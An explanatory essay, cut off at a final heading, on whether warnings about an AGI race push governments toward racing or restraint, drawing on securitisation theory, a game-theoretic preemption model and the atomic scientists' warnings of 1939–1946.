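# Can warning the public about an AGI race make governments race harder?

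## How a warning could speed up the race it warns about

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, which build most of the leading American AI models, agreed that their industry must slow down. Within days President Donald Trump rejected the idea. He argued that America was ahead of China and should stay ahead because "whoever wins with AI wins" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*).

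People who give such warnings usually want governments to slow AI development or make it safer, but the warnings could have the opposite effect. A minister who hears that AI may soon surpass the human mind, and that a foreign competitor is close to having it, learns that the prize is large and time is short. An obvious response is to spend more, work in secret and move faster. Evidence on whether governments respond this way comes from nuclear weapons and missiles in the twentieth century, recent AI policy in the United States and China, and framing experiments, which are surveys that give randomly chosen groups different messages and compare their answers.

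Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than that. An AGI race is a competition between companies or states to build AGI first, in which each fears the consequences of coming second. Governments can respond with safety measures, which restrain or check development, such as testing rules, liability, limits on speed and international agreements. They can also respond with race measures, which are meant to help them build AGI first, such as subsidies, crash programmes, deregulation and export controls aimed at a rival.

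Governments often compete and cooperate at the same time. In September 2026, the Trump administration rejected calls to slow down, citing the race with China, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he was open to talks with Beijing on shared risks, according to Curi and Caputo (2026) in *Scoop*. By November, the two governments planned to share testing methods and open a direct channel for alerts about serious AI incidents while continuing to compete, The Straits Times reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

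A government's next measure, whether for safety or for racing, is therefore poor proof that a warning worked or backfired. It also matters who warned whom, about what, and whether the warning named a rival. The hardest thing to establish is what the government would have done anyway. The Trump administration held its view before the executives spoke, although Trump's answer looks like a reaction to them. In June, Bessent had called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" on AI, in a speech covered in *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (Seth, 2026). A few days before the executives spoke, he warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won, according to *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (Gonzalez, 2026). Earlier warnings may still have helped to form the administration's view.

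### The danger message and the rival message

Most warnings about AGI contain two messages that are easy to confuse. The danger message is that the technology could harm everyone, whoever builds it. The rival message is that a competitor may get it first, which would be a disaster.

The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of 2023, signed by the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, is close to a pure danger message. It calls for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI", ranks that risk with pandemics and nuclear war, and mentions no country. Bessent's remarks are close to a pure rival message. Many warnings combine the two. In a September 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for a slowdown and also wrote that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" to the United States and the world, as The News International reported in *China hits back at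 Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026).

The two claims lead to different policies. If AGI is dangerous whoever builds it, a government's own programme is part of the problem, but if the threat is a competitor, that programme is the remedy. A government that hears both messages has to choose between them, and its military and electoral concerns may lead it to choose differently than the speaker hoped.

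### What it takes to make something a matter of survival

Political scientists have a theory of how talk of this kind changes what a government can do. In the process they call securitisation, people come to accept an issue as a threat to survival that justifies measures outside normal politics. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), and Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) apply it to American debates about AI in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*.

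The process starts when a speaker with enough standing to get a hearing, the "securitising actor", describes an existential threat, meaning a danger to the survival of something the audience values. That valued thing, the "referent object", is traditionally the nation, but it can be anything from a single person to the whole of humanity. The speaker then asks for extraordinary measures that the ordinary rules would forbid or delay, such as secrecy or emergency powers. These measures become legitimate only after the audience, which may be a cabinet, a parliament or the voters, accepts the claim.

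The theory explains how an issue gains its special status, whether or not the danger is real. A speaker can convince people of a threat to survival that doesn't exist, or fail to convince them of a real one. The theory therefore does not imply that people who sound alarms are making things up.

The effect of a warning about AGI depends mostly on its referent object, the thing it says must be protected. If that is humanity, the threat is the technology, and the fitting extraordinary measure is some joint restraint that states would normally refuse. If it is the United States, the threat is China with the technology, and the fitting measure is a crash programme. In 2009, Buzan and Wæver gave the name "macrosecuritisation" to cases where the thing to protect is larger than a state, and Nathan Sears later built on this idea to explain why warnings to great powers fail. National and global versions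 can coexist, but Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that, in practice, competition between states tends to undermine the coordination that the global version requires.

There are also two kinds of security language. Threat-based language identifies an adversary, calls for urgent action and justifies exceptional steps, including secrecy and action without the usual constraints. Risk-based language describes conditions that could lead to harm, often with no adversary, and justifies precautions and safety margins. In normal politics, by contrast, officials weigh AI's dangers against other goods and compromise.

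Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells looked for these grammars in twenty-five American texts from government bodies, technical organisations and the press. They tagged passages with thirty codes and counted how often the codes appeared together. "Regulation" appeared with "catastrophic" nineteen times and with "adversary" once, while "militarization" never appeared with "catastrophic" but appeared with "adversary" eighteen times. This split almost exactly matches the one between the danger message and the rival message. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI falls on the regulatory side. Its dominant codes are risk (42 per cent) and regulation (20 per cent), although it also mentions national security as something to protect. The sample is small and the researchers picked it, and codes that appear together in a document need not lead to the matching policy. Still, the counts make it harder to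 treat "security framing" as one thing with one effect.

### Routes from warning to racing

People who warn that AGI is dangerous also advertise its power. To a defence ministry, an AI strong enough to escape everyone's control sounds strong enough to defeat anyone. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* reported that officials believed AGI would greatly strengthen surveillance, military research and cyber-offence, and raised the possibility that the first nation to have it could take an adversary's nuclear arsenal offline. A warning can have this effect without mentioning a rival, because listeners will think of one themselves.

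When the speaker does name an enemy, people judge a national AI programme by whether it keeps up with that competitor. A programme that could otherwise have finished late and still been good now loses ground with every delay. An official who orders a six-month delay for testing has to defend letting the competitor gain six months.

A warning may also change which part of government handles AI. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells found that the type of government body seemed to shape the language it used, which fits earlier studies of flood management and climate change. If a science or commerce department hands AI over to defence and intelligence agencies, which focus on adversaries and tend to work in secret, that secrecy also excludes the outside scientists who would be best placed to find a safety problem.

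A race also lets companies argue that the cheap electricity, quick permits or public money they want for commercial reasons would serve the national interest. In his essay, Amodei asked Washington to deny China powerful AI chips and the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Whatever his motive, those controls would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. A lobbyist for any American AI laboratory can quote that part of the essay and leave out the part about slowing down.

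Finally, the rival also hears the warning, and each side saw the proposed slowdown as helping the other. China's Foreign Ministry called Amodei's warning fearmongering. Chinese state media called the slowdown push an American containment strategy, while Trump called it a conspiracy that benefits China, according to Hsiao (2026), in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*.

A warning about an AGI race can lead to what international relations scholars call a security dilemma, a term John Herz coined in 1950. One state's steps to protect itself make others feel less safe, so they respond in kind, and both sides end up more heavily armed and no safer. Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the dilemma is worst when attack has the advantage over defence and nobody can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. AGI seems to meet both conditions, at least as governments imagine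 it. The first state to build it may gain a decisive advantage, and a data centre built for defensive research looks like any other from the outside. A warning in Washington that China is close can justify an American programme, which Beijing then takes as proof that the Americans are racing.

### Routes from warning to restraint

The case for warning starts from governments' self-interest. A government that believes an AI built in its own laboratory could kill its citizens has reason to hold back, even if it cares nothing for people abroad. It also has less reason to race, because a weapon is useful only if it obeys its owner, and a state gains nothing by being the first to build a superintelligence that nobody can control. Warnings that focus on loss of control therefore weaken the advertisement effect, while those that focus on the technology's power strengthen it.

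Public alarm can raise the political risk of recklessness for politicians, who might otherwise leave the issue to specialists. It can also give rivals an issue on which their interests overlap. The planned US-Chinese alert channel is a modest example, since a state that thought AI accidents were harmless would have no use for a channel to report them. And when officials take up a warning in the language of risk, they usually create an office with testers, reporting rules and a budget, and that office may outlast the alarm.

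A warning can also help by reaching a rival government. If Chinese officials conclude that American experts sincerely fear the technology, they may examine their own programme more closely. But an essay that also demands chip controls gives them a reason to doubt that the fear is sincere.

### A worked illustration

A small sum shows how these pressures can combine. It is an illustration, and its numbers measure nothing in the world.

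Suppose a state must decide whether to race. Racing lowers the rival's chance of victory by *a*, and the harm from losing to the rival would be *L*. Racing also raises the chance of a catastrophe by *k*, and the harm from a catastrophe would be *D*. The state races if the expected benefit, *aL*, is greater than the expected harm, *kD*.

Let *a* = 0.3, *L* = 10, *k* = 0.02 and *D* = 100. Racing then has a benefit of 3 and a harm of 2, so the state races. Now suppose a warning changes what the state believes.

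| What the warning does | Benefit of racing (*aL*) | Harm of racing (*kD*) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 2 | Races, by a margin of 1 |
| Doubles *k* (danger message) | 3 | 4 | Holds back |
| Doubles *L* (rival message) | 6 | 2 | Races, by a margin of 4 |
| Doubles both | 6 | 4 | Races, by a margin of 2 |

In the last row, the state believes that racing is twice as dangerous as it had thought, yet it favors racing by a wider margin than it did before the warning. The danger message was accurate, but the rival message outweighed it.

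Once *k* has doubled, *L* has to rise only from 10 to a little over 13, less than a doubling, for the state to start racing again. At about 17, the margin in favor of racing is back to its original size. On these figures, a fairly mild message about the rival can cancel a strong message about the danger, though other starting figures would give other tipping points. No message will stop a state from racing if *aL* starts far above *kD*, or make it race if *aL* starts far below.

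The sum also simplifies by treating the state as a single rational decision-maker and by counting the loss from defeat but not the joy of winning. Most importantly, it treats *k*, the *extra* chance of catastrophe from this state's racing, as fixed, although *k* depends on the rival. If the rival is going to build a dangerous AGI regardless, this state's restraint may prevent very little, and *k* shrinks towards zero. If *k* reaches zero, no warning about the size of the catastrophe can change the result, because any *D* multiplied by zero is zero.

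### When the catastrophe drops out of the sum

The finance scholar David Tan (2025) works out this case in full in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. The paper models the AGI race as a preemption game, in which each player chooses when to act and fears that the other will act first. The players are two states. The first to deploy AGI is the Leader and the other is the Follower.

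A working AGI is worth *V*, and deploying it costs *I*. With probability *p* the system is safe, and *p* rises with the time spent on safety research. Otherwise there is a catastrophe, which costs each state *D*. The Follower gets a share *S* of the prize, which Tan expects to be close to zero. The two payoffs are:

Leader: (1 − *S*)*pV* − (1 − *p*)*D* − *I*

Follower: *SpV* − (1 − *p*)*D*

The catastrophe term, (1 − *p*)*D*, is the same in both lines, because a global disaster spares nobody for having waited. To find the point at which a state stops being content to follow, Tan sets the two payoffs equal, and the term cancels. What remains is a trigger value for the prize:

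*V* = *I* / ((1 − 2*S*)*p*)

This threshold does not depend on *D*, so above it each state would rather lead than follow, however severe the catastrophe. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

In an invented example, *I* is 10, *p* is 0.8, *D* is 100 and *S* is zero. The trigger is then 12.5, but a Leader that counts its own share of the expected catastrophe breaks even only when the prize reaches 37.5. Tan calls the range between those two values the suicide region. There, a state deploys to avoid coming second even though it expects to lose by deploying. A worse catastrophe makes the region larger. If *D* doubles to 200, the trigger stays at 12.5 but the break-even point rises to 62.5.

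On Tan's account, nuclear deterrence worked differently because a state that refrained from a first strike could expect to survive. The harm of nuclear war therefore counted against striking but not against waiting, so greater expected harm led to more caution. The Lowy Institute published a short policy version of the argument, in which everyone shares the risk of extinction from an AGI race but only the winner gains supremacy.

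States have more reason to race if each thinks its own AGI would be safer than its rival's. Leading then seems to reduce the chance of catastrophe, so Tan adds a "saviour premium" to the value of leading, equal to *D* times the difference in safety. With the figures above, a state that rates its own system at 0.8 and the rival's at 0.75 has a trigger of 6.25, half the original. Doubling *D* lowers the trigger to zero, so any prize is enough. The actors who most fear catastrophe and least trust their rivals therefore have the strongest reason to hurry. Tan sees this reasoning in the public justifications that Amodei, Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman have given for building advanced AI themselves.

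Tan applies the result to "warning shots", limited disasters that many people expect to frighten governments into cooperation. A warning shot raises everyone's estimate of *D*. Since the trigger does not depend on *D*, the race continues, and it speeds up if each side thinks it would be safer than the other. Only a shock that leads governments to change the payoffs would help. A verbal warning that changes only *D* should not help either. A rival message, however, changes the trigger directly. On these figures, a government that expected the runner-up to keep a quarter of the prize would have a trigger of 25. If it becomes convinced that second place gets nothing, the trigger drops to 12.5.

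The credibility of this argument depends on its assumptions. Tan assumes that the winner takes nearly everything and that a catastrophe hurts both sides equally. Tan acknowledges that states may differ in their exposure, and argues that the cancellation would still hold with more players. The most important assumption is that the rival is already racing and will deploy if this state does not. The indifference condition compares leading with following and omits the possibility that nobody deploys.

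The third possibility, that neither state deploys, makes a large difference. Take a prize of 25, in the middle of the suicide region. The Leader's payoff is −10 and the Follower's is −20, so a state that expects its rival to deploy will try to deploy first. If neither deploys, both get zero, which is better than either payoff, so a state that trusts its rival to wait has no reason to move. The same payoffs can therefore lead to a race or a halt, depending on what each side believes about the other. On this reading, the danger message does have an effect, because raising *D* from 100 to 200 extends the range in which a mutual halt can hold from prizes below 37.5 to prizes below 62.5. Tan describes a widening suicide region, which is also a widening region in which two states that could trust each other would both prefer to stop.

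A 2025 RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon is closer to this second reading. By Tan's account, they find that mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from misalignment, meaning an AGI that pursues goals its makers did not intend, exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan attributes the disagreement to timing, since the RAND model covers states that can still choose whether to start a race, while Tan's covers states already in one. Tan also says the theory is consistent with events in 2024 and 2025, when American and Chinese developers sped up while experts warned of the dangers. Those events are equally consistent with companies chasing profits and paying little attention to the experts.

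### What a binding agreement would change

If belief about the rival decides the outcome, an agreement that each side can check is more useful than another estimate of the danger. In the simple sum, a verified halt lowers *a*, because once the rival has stopped, racing does little to reduce the rival's chance of winning. If *a* falls from 0.3 to 0.1, the benefit of racing is 1 and the harm is 2, so the state holds back. The mixed warning that doubles both *L* and *k* then raises the benefit to 2 and the harm to 4, which strengthens the state's restraint, even though the same warning made it race harder when there was no agreement.

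Tan doubts that voluntary pauses can achieve this, because they leave the payoffs unchanged. One remedy is a penalty that falls only on the Leader. A developer would deposit money before deployment and forfeit it for deploying without independent safety certification, whether or not disaster followed. Because the Follower pays nothing, this cost does not cancel out. In the example, a forfeit that adds 100 to the Leader's cost of failure raises the trigger from 12.5 to 37.5. Raising it to the point where deployment is worthwhile for both states together would take a forfeit of twice *D*, the equivalent of two global catastrophes, and Tan concedes that nobody could post a deposit that large. Smaller deposits would still slow deployment. Between states, it is also unclear who would hold the money.

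The other remedy is to share the gains. If a treaty guaranteed the runner-up two-fifths of them, the trigger in the example would rise to 62.5, the level at which deployment benefits the two states jointly. An even split would remove the trigger, because a state would never do better by leading than by following.

Verification supports both arrangements, but Tan finds that its effect changes over time. While inspections show that neither side is near AGI, the leading state has time to work on safety. Near the end of the race, the same inspections may show the lagging state that it is about to lose, and it may then deploy whatever it has. Tan proposes pairing inspections with a guaranteed share of the prize, so that the lagging state still has a reason to wait.

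## The atomic scientists' two warnings, 1939 to 1946

Between 1939 and 1946, a small circle of physicists gave two warnings about atomic bombs. In 1939 they privately told President Franklin Roosevelt that Nazi Germany might build one. After Hiroshima they told the public that the bomb endangered everyone and needed international control. Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein took part both times.

The first warning was close to a pure rival message, and the second was mainly a danger message. Few other episodes let us compare two warnings from nearly the same speakers about nearly the same technology. But the circumstances changed between them. In 1939 the bomb was hypothetical and Europe was about to go to war over other matters. By the autumn of 1945 the war was over and the United States had used two bombs.

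### The letter about a German bomb

German chemists split the uranium nucleus at the end of 1938, and physicists elsewhere soon saw that the reaction might be used to make a weapon. Szilard, a Hungarian refugee, wrote a letter to Roosevelt with help from fellow Hungarians Edward Teller and Eugene Wigner. According to Time, Teller then drove him to Long Island to get Einstein's signature. In the letter, dated 2 August 1939, Einstein warned that Germany might be working on atomic weapons and urged Roosevelt to secure uranium ore and support American research. He did not suggest that the bomb would also be dangerous in American hands.

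Roosevelt learned of the letter more than two months later, when Alexander Sachs, an economist and friend, came to discuss it with him on 11 October, according to the Department of Energy. Eight days later Roosevelt wrote to Einstein that he had set up a committee of Sachs and representatives of the Army and Navy to study uranium. He believed that the United States could not risk letting Hitler be the only one with such bombs, according to the Atomic Archive's online history, *The Manhattan Project*.

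The rival message had reached its audience and persuaded him, but very little followed. In early 1940 the committee recommended limited research, on which the government spent $6,000, as Blank (2023) notes in *Before there was Oppenheimer there was Vannevar Bush*. By early 1941 the committee had decided that atomic bombs were possible in theory but unlikely to arrive soon, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2014) writes in *A bomb without Einstein?*

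A British finding changed this. Britain had set up the MAUD Committee in spring 1940, and its members built on calculations by two refugee physicists, Rudolf Peierls and Otto Frisch. In July 1941 a draft of the committee's report reached Vannevar Bush, who ran American war research, and his colleague James Conant. According to the Atomic Archive, the committee had concluded that a pure enough lump of uranium-235, the rare form that splits most easily, would sustain fission even with fast neutrons. Fast neutrons mattered because a reaction that depends on slowed neutrons blows the material apart before much of it has split. The bomb therefore looked much easier to build than the Americans had thought, and the British sent the physicist Mark Oliphant to the United States to make sure the Americans understood.

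Conant had wanted to shelve the uranium work until the war ended. In September 1941, though, he said he now had plans for a definite weapon before him, and "if such a weapon is going to be made, we must do it first" (Nuclear Museum, 2014). On 9 October Bush took the British findings to Roosevelt, who told him to move as quickly as possible but not to start production without further permission (Atomic Archive).

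The group that knew what was at stake stayed very small. In March 1942, Bush (1942) reported in *Bush's Letter to Roosevelt* that only five people, including himself, were considering general policy and international relations. By late 1942 the Army was running a full bomb-making programme, the Manhattan Project, under General Leslie Groves. Some Americans now use its name for the AGI programme they want from their government.

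### How much the letter caused

Wellerstein thinks very little would have changed without Einstein's letter, though popular accounts often treat it as leading directly to the Manhattan Project. Roosevelt had already heard about fission, a committee like the one the letter prompted might have started anyway, and it isn't clear that the bomb project needed the committee at all. But he thinks that without the British push, the United States would probably not have had a bomb by the summer of 1945.

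The Nuclear Museum disagrees and calls the letter vital, because Roosevelt responded by creating the uranium committee, whose successor, the S-1 Committee, moved the work from research to development in 1941. But Bush and his allies had to take the work away from the first committee before it made progress, so the link between the committees is weak evidence that the letter produced the bomb. Britain was already at work and the United States was about to enter the war, so someone would probably have shown Bush the MAUD findings even without the letter.

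American officials feared a German bomb in both 1939 and 1941, but by 1941 they had stronger evidence that a bomb would work. In this case, the government responded to a named rival and a doubtful technology by setting up a committee, and it began a crash programme only when the technology looked real. Fear of Germany still contributed to that decision, since Conant's "first" implies a rival.

The letter mattered more afterwards, as a justification for the bomb. Wellerstein reports that the government slipped it into many early copies of the Smyth Report, its official account of the project. If Einstein, a famous pacifist, had thought the bomb necessary, few people would feel able to object.

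### The race after Germany dropped out

The United States had little reliable intelligence about the German programme until late in the war. In late 1944, Alsos, a mission that followed the Allied armies through Europe in search of German atomic scientists and their papers, found documents in Strasbourg that revealed the state of the programme. According to the Atomic Archive, the German work had foundered by mid-1942 and never left the laboratory. The Manhattan Project didn't get fully going until months after that, so only the Allies were racing for nearly all of the race that Szilard feared.

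*Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb* (Byers, 2002) reports that fear of a German bomb began to fade in 1943, when the war turned against Germany. Many of the project's scientists started to worry instead about what would follow the war, but the work continued. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos at the end of 1944 because he no longer saw Germany as a reason to stay. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the project tested a bomb in July. In August, American aircraft dropped two bombs on Japan, a country Einstein's letter had not mentioned.

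By then the project had cost about $1.9 billion. It had factories and a general in charge, and it was now directed at a new enemy. The discovery that Germany had no bomb came too late to stop a project that fear of a German bomb had helped to start.

### The warning on behalf of everyone

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr took a different message to Winston Churchill in May 1944 and to Roosevelt in August. He proposed that the United States tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and open talks on international control before an arms race began. Churchill responded that Bohr was "very near the edge of mortal crimes", and Roosevelt came to suspect Bohr of being a security risk, as Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) recount in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of the attempts to govern the bomb in the 1940s. From inside the government, Bush and Conant told Henry Stimson, the secretary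 of war, in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years and that excessive secrecy could itself lead to a race with the Soviet Union.

In a report dated 11 June 1945, a committee at the project's Chicago laboratory, led by James Franck and including Szilard, argued that bombing Japanese cities without warning would "precipitate the race of armaments" and damage the chances of an agreement on control. Officials censored the report, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *'Oppenheimer', the bomb, and arms control, then and now* (2023). A panel of four senior physicists, including J. Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi, favored immediate military use.

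This second warning therefore became public only after Hiroshima. The scientists then formed associations, gave interviews and radio talks, and founded the Bulletin to explain what atomic weapons would do. Between October and December 1945, about thirty of them went to Washington to lobby. They argued that there was no "atomic secret" to protect, since the basic physics was public, and that the Soviet Union would have a bomb within a few years. This prediction was also a kind of warning about a rival, but the scientists used it to argue that a monopoly could not last, so an agreement was worth having.

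The campaign influenced policy. Zaidi and Dafoe find that domestic pressure forced President Harry Truman to commit the country to the principle of international control before his secretary of state, James Byrnes, had tried to get anything from Moscow in return. In November 1945 the United States, Britain and Canada called for international action to prevent the destructive use of atomic energy, and in December Stalin agreed to a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Few of these officials would have taken such proposals seriously a year earlier, though the war's tens of millions of deaths and the founding of the United Nations also helped make radical ideas respectable.

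Public opinion was less settled than the pressure on Truman suggests. In September 1945 about 70 per cent of Americans did not want to share the secret of the bomb, but 90 per cent thought the United States could not keep it for long. In October only 17 per cent supported control through the UN Security Council, while 67 per cent wanted the major countries to agree never to use atomic bombs in war. By 1947 a majority believed the bomb made war less likely, and a majority was also willing to start an atomic war.

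The questions differed too much to show a trend, but people seem to have much preferred making a promise to handing anything over. The scientists may have contributed to this without meaning to. If the bomb was as terrible as they said, and if there was a secret behind it, people would naturally want to guard the secret. The scientists tried hard to convince people that no such secret existed, with limited effect.

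### What international control would have required

In January 1946 Byrnes set up a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who had run the Tennessee Valley Authority. Their consultants, led by Oppenheimer, assumed that inspection alone would fail. If states kept their own uranium mines and plants, inspectors would always be looking for small diversions of material to weapons. The consultants proposed instead that a UN Atomic Development Authority own the world's uranium and carry out every activity with a military use. States could still run power plants and do peaceful research. Anyone else found mining or enriching uranium would be breaking the rules, whatever their stated purpose.

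Two further ideas made the scheme look workable. The Authority would spread its plants across countries in a "strategic balance", so that no one country could seize them all if the arrangement collapsed. It would also give national power plants only "denatured" fuel, uranium or plutonium mixed with another isotope to spoil it for weapons. The plan relied on denaturing even though the technique was speculative. Other scientists criticised the idea as soon as the plan became public, and it did not work.

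Truman then appointed the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal at the UN. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the Acheson-Lilienthal plan and changed it. On 14 June 1946 he told the Commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead". Five days later Andrei Gromyko presented a Soviet plan that reversed the order of the steps.

| | Acheson-Lilienthal, March 1946 | Baruch, June 1946 | Gromyko, June 1946 |
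|---|---|---|---|
| Mines and plants | The UN Authority owns the mines and all dangerous plants | The Authority runs the most dangerous activities and licenses or inspects the rest | States keep them |
| American bombs | The US hands over its weapons and plants in stages once the Authority exists | The US gives up its bombs in stages as controls take effect | All states destroy their bombs within three months |
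| First step | Setting up the Authority | A survey of Soviet resources | A ban on making, holding or using bombs |
| Violations | No position on the veto | Swift punishment, possibly by atomic attack, with no veto | Each state punishes its own violators, and the Security Council veto stays |

The negotiators spent much of their time arguing over the veto, although the veto probably mattered little. Acheson and others pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the other powers could respond however they liked, up to war, and no UN vote would stop them.

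The order of the steps was a much harder problem. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, compared it to a card game. The Soviet Union had two cards: American ignorance of how far its research had got, and American ignorance of its uranium. The United States had bombs, working factories, long-range aircraft and bases around the globe. Under Baruch's plan, Moscow would first show both cards, and Washington would then decide whether to keep playing. Gromyko's plan was no fairer, because it required the United States to disarm before anyone could check that the others had kept their word.

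### Why Washington and Moscow balked

Many American officials were lukewarm at best about international control of the bomb. Their army was shrinking and could not have stopped a Soviet invasion of Western Europe, so they wanted the bomb as a deterrent. Some also expected it to win them diplomatic concessions. And they thought they had plenty of time. From November 1945, Groves usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb, but it tested one in August 1949.

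Groves based his estimate partly on a secret Anglo-American effort to buy up the world's good uranium ore, which he could not discuss, so few people could contradict him. Bush, Conant and Szilard believed the Soviet Union could find enough ore, but the project's secrecy rules had kept them from making their case. The first warning thus hindered the second, because the fear of Germany had helped to create a secret military organisation whose head then used that secrecy to win arguments against the scientists who wanted international control.

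The official who most wanted American supremacy kept telling people that the Soviet Union was far behind, which also complicates any simple story about how messages about a rival affect a race. If the Soviet Union was twenty years away from a bomb, Washington had no reason to hurry or to give anything up. A government can race because its rival is close, but it can also grow complacent when the rival seems distant and neglect an agreement that it will later want.

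Stalin had even less interest in a deal. The historian David Holloway writes that on 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin signed a decree that turned the Soviet project into a crash programme. Stalin saw the use of the bomb as a move against the Soviet Union. He opposed letting foreign inspectors into the country and did not want a treaty that might lock in America's lead, even briefly. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb.

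Soviet papers in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* collection show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily believe an agreement was possible or desirable. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), Stalin correctly judged that Truman and Baruch would not compromise either. On 31 December 1946, the UN commission approved the Baruch Plan by ten votes, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan then failed because the Soviet Union opposed it in the Security Council.

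Goodwill would not have removed the problem underlying both governments' objections. The United States could trust a ban only if inspectors could go anywhere in the Soviet Union and find a hidden bomb plant. But that access would also have shown the only country with atomic bombs where everything else in the Soviet Union was. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine a scheme that would have told the Americans enough without the Soviet government seeing it as a threat to its existence. Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko argue, in a book that the Rising Powers Initiative describes, that cooperation on the bomb had to be total because partial steps would protect nobody.

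### Sears's theory of failed warnings

Nathan Sears, a Canadian scholar of international relations, tried to explain such failures in general (the memorial page *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)* collects his work). He studied macrosecuritisation on behalf of humanity. By his definition, this fails when someone with a reasonable claim to speak on an issue calls it a threat to humanity's survival and proposes extraordinary action to avert it, but states do not do enough to reduce the danger.

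Sears looked at ten attempts and counted four as full or partial successes: those on the ozone hole, nuclear winter, the spread of nuclear weapons, and biological weapons. The other six were on the international control of atomic energy, global warming, the prohibition of nuclear weapons, artificial intelligence, the climate emergency, and biodiversity loss. He studied three cases in depth: atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention, and AI since 2014.

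He found that the outcome depended mainly on whether the great powers agreed or competed. In each case, a story about protecting humanity competed with one about protecting the nation. When the national story prevailed, leaders feared their rivals more than the common danger. Three conditions affected which story prevailed: the stability of the balance of power, the influence and interests of each story's domestic advocates, and political leaders' beliefs about the threats.

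The definition of failure is broad enough to include both a government that ignores a warning and one that responds by building more weapons. The difference between the two is most of what matters when asking whether warnings backfire. The theory may also be circular. If the evidence that the national story prevailed is that states chose to compete, then that story cannot explain why they competed. The theory needs evidence that the story changed first and policy followed.

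### Did the framing decide the outcome?

There is some evidence of that kind from Washington. Fear for humanity pushed Truman towards international control of atomic energy in late 1945. In February 1946 the press reported that Soviet spies had sought atomic information, and support for international control dropped among the public and officials. The public now wanted the military to have a strong role in atomic energy at home, and Truman gave in. Even some scientists became less vocal after rumours that the House Un-American Activities Committee would investigate their colleagues at the Oak Ridge plant. In March Truman chose Baruch, largely because Congress and conservatives would accept him, and Baruch made the American plan tougher.

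But when the spy story appeared, Washington and Moscow were already quarrelling over Poland, Romania and Germany, and they would soon quarrel over Iran and Turkey. American officials may have adopted the national story because they had stopped trusting the Soviet Union, in which case distrust was the cause and the framing expressed it.

The theory explains Moscow's behaviour less well. Stalin ordered his crash programme before the American scientists began their public campaign, and the Soviet Union had no open debate that a story about humanity could have won. Even if the American government had been wholly sincere, the negotiators would have faced Stalin's refusal to admit inspectors.

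Stimson's change of mind shows that a new framing could do little by itself. In July 1945 he wanted to demand that the Soviet Union liberalise before the United States cooperated on the bomb. By September he was more worried about the bomb and proposed a simple covenant under which Moscow would not develop atomic weapons, and the West would not use its own and would share the peaceful uses of atomic energy. He had come round to something like the scientists' view, but his proposal had no safeguards or penalties, so it didn't address enforcement, the problem that made an agreement so difficult.

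One of Sears's own examples of success suggests that verification is not the whole explanation either. The superpowers signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 although it had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union then secretly violated it on a large scale. President Richard Nixon had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, partly because the United States had other ways to deter an attack. Governments will sometimes sign an agreement they cannot check if they think they are giving up little, but in 1946 neither side thought that about the atomic bomb.

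Zaidi and Dafoe argue that international control failed for several reasons, each sufficient on its own. Better-run policymaking would probably not have saved it. They list some larger changes that might have, including Stalin's death in 1945, equal military strength on the two sides, fewer clashes of interest, and leaders who were far more worried about a nuclear arms race. A warning could have brought about only the last of these, and it would have had to worry Stalin as well as Truman.

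Distrust and the lack of workable verification therefore seem enough to explain why there was no agreement. The framing helps explain details on the American side, such as why the plan became harsher and why officials gave up on it so soon. By mid-1946 the administration was negotiating mainly for propaganda.

*Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* (2024), which also covers the atomic talks of the 1940s, offers a different explanation. A warning about extinction implies that humanity's time may run out, while the system of sovereign states rests on the assumption that time goes on indefinitely. Officials who work inside that system tend to treat even the bomb as something the world can live with forever. This explanation fits what happened after 1946, but so does the simpler one that each government wanted the weapon.

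### Whether the second warning backfired

There is little sign that the scientists' public campaign made the arms race worse. The American stockpile was tiny throughout the talks. At the end of 1946 it held about seven bombs, although a military plan that January had assumed 196. The stockpile passed 100 bombs in 1949 and had passed 10,000 by 1959, and the United States developed the hydrogen bomb in response to the Soviet test of 1949. Stalin was reacting to Hiroshima, from which he learned more about the bomb's power than he could have from any physicist's speech.

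American military planners seem to have expected warnings about the danger to hold the country back. In a report that Zaidi and Dafoe quote, the Joint Chiefs of Staff warned that security could suffer if the public in democracies learned of the horrors of mass destruction while people in police states did not. That is a reason to keep warnings quiet, but it makes sense only if frightened voters become less willing to fight. The second warning failed to stop a race that the two governments already had their own reasons to run.

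### No agreement at first, then lock-in

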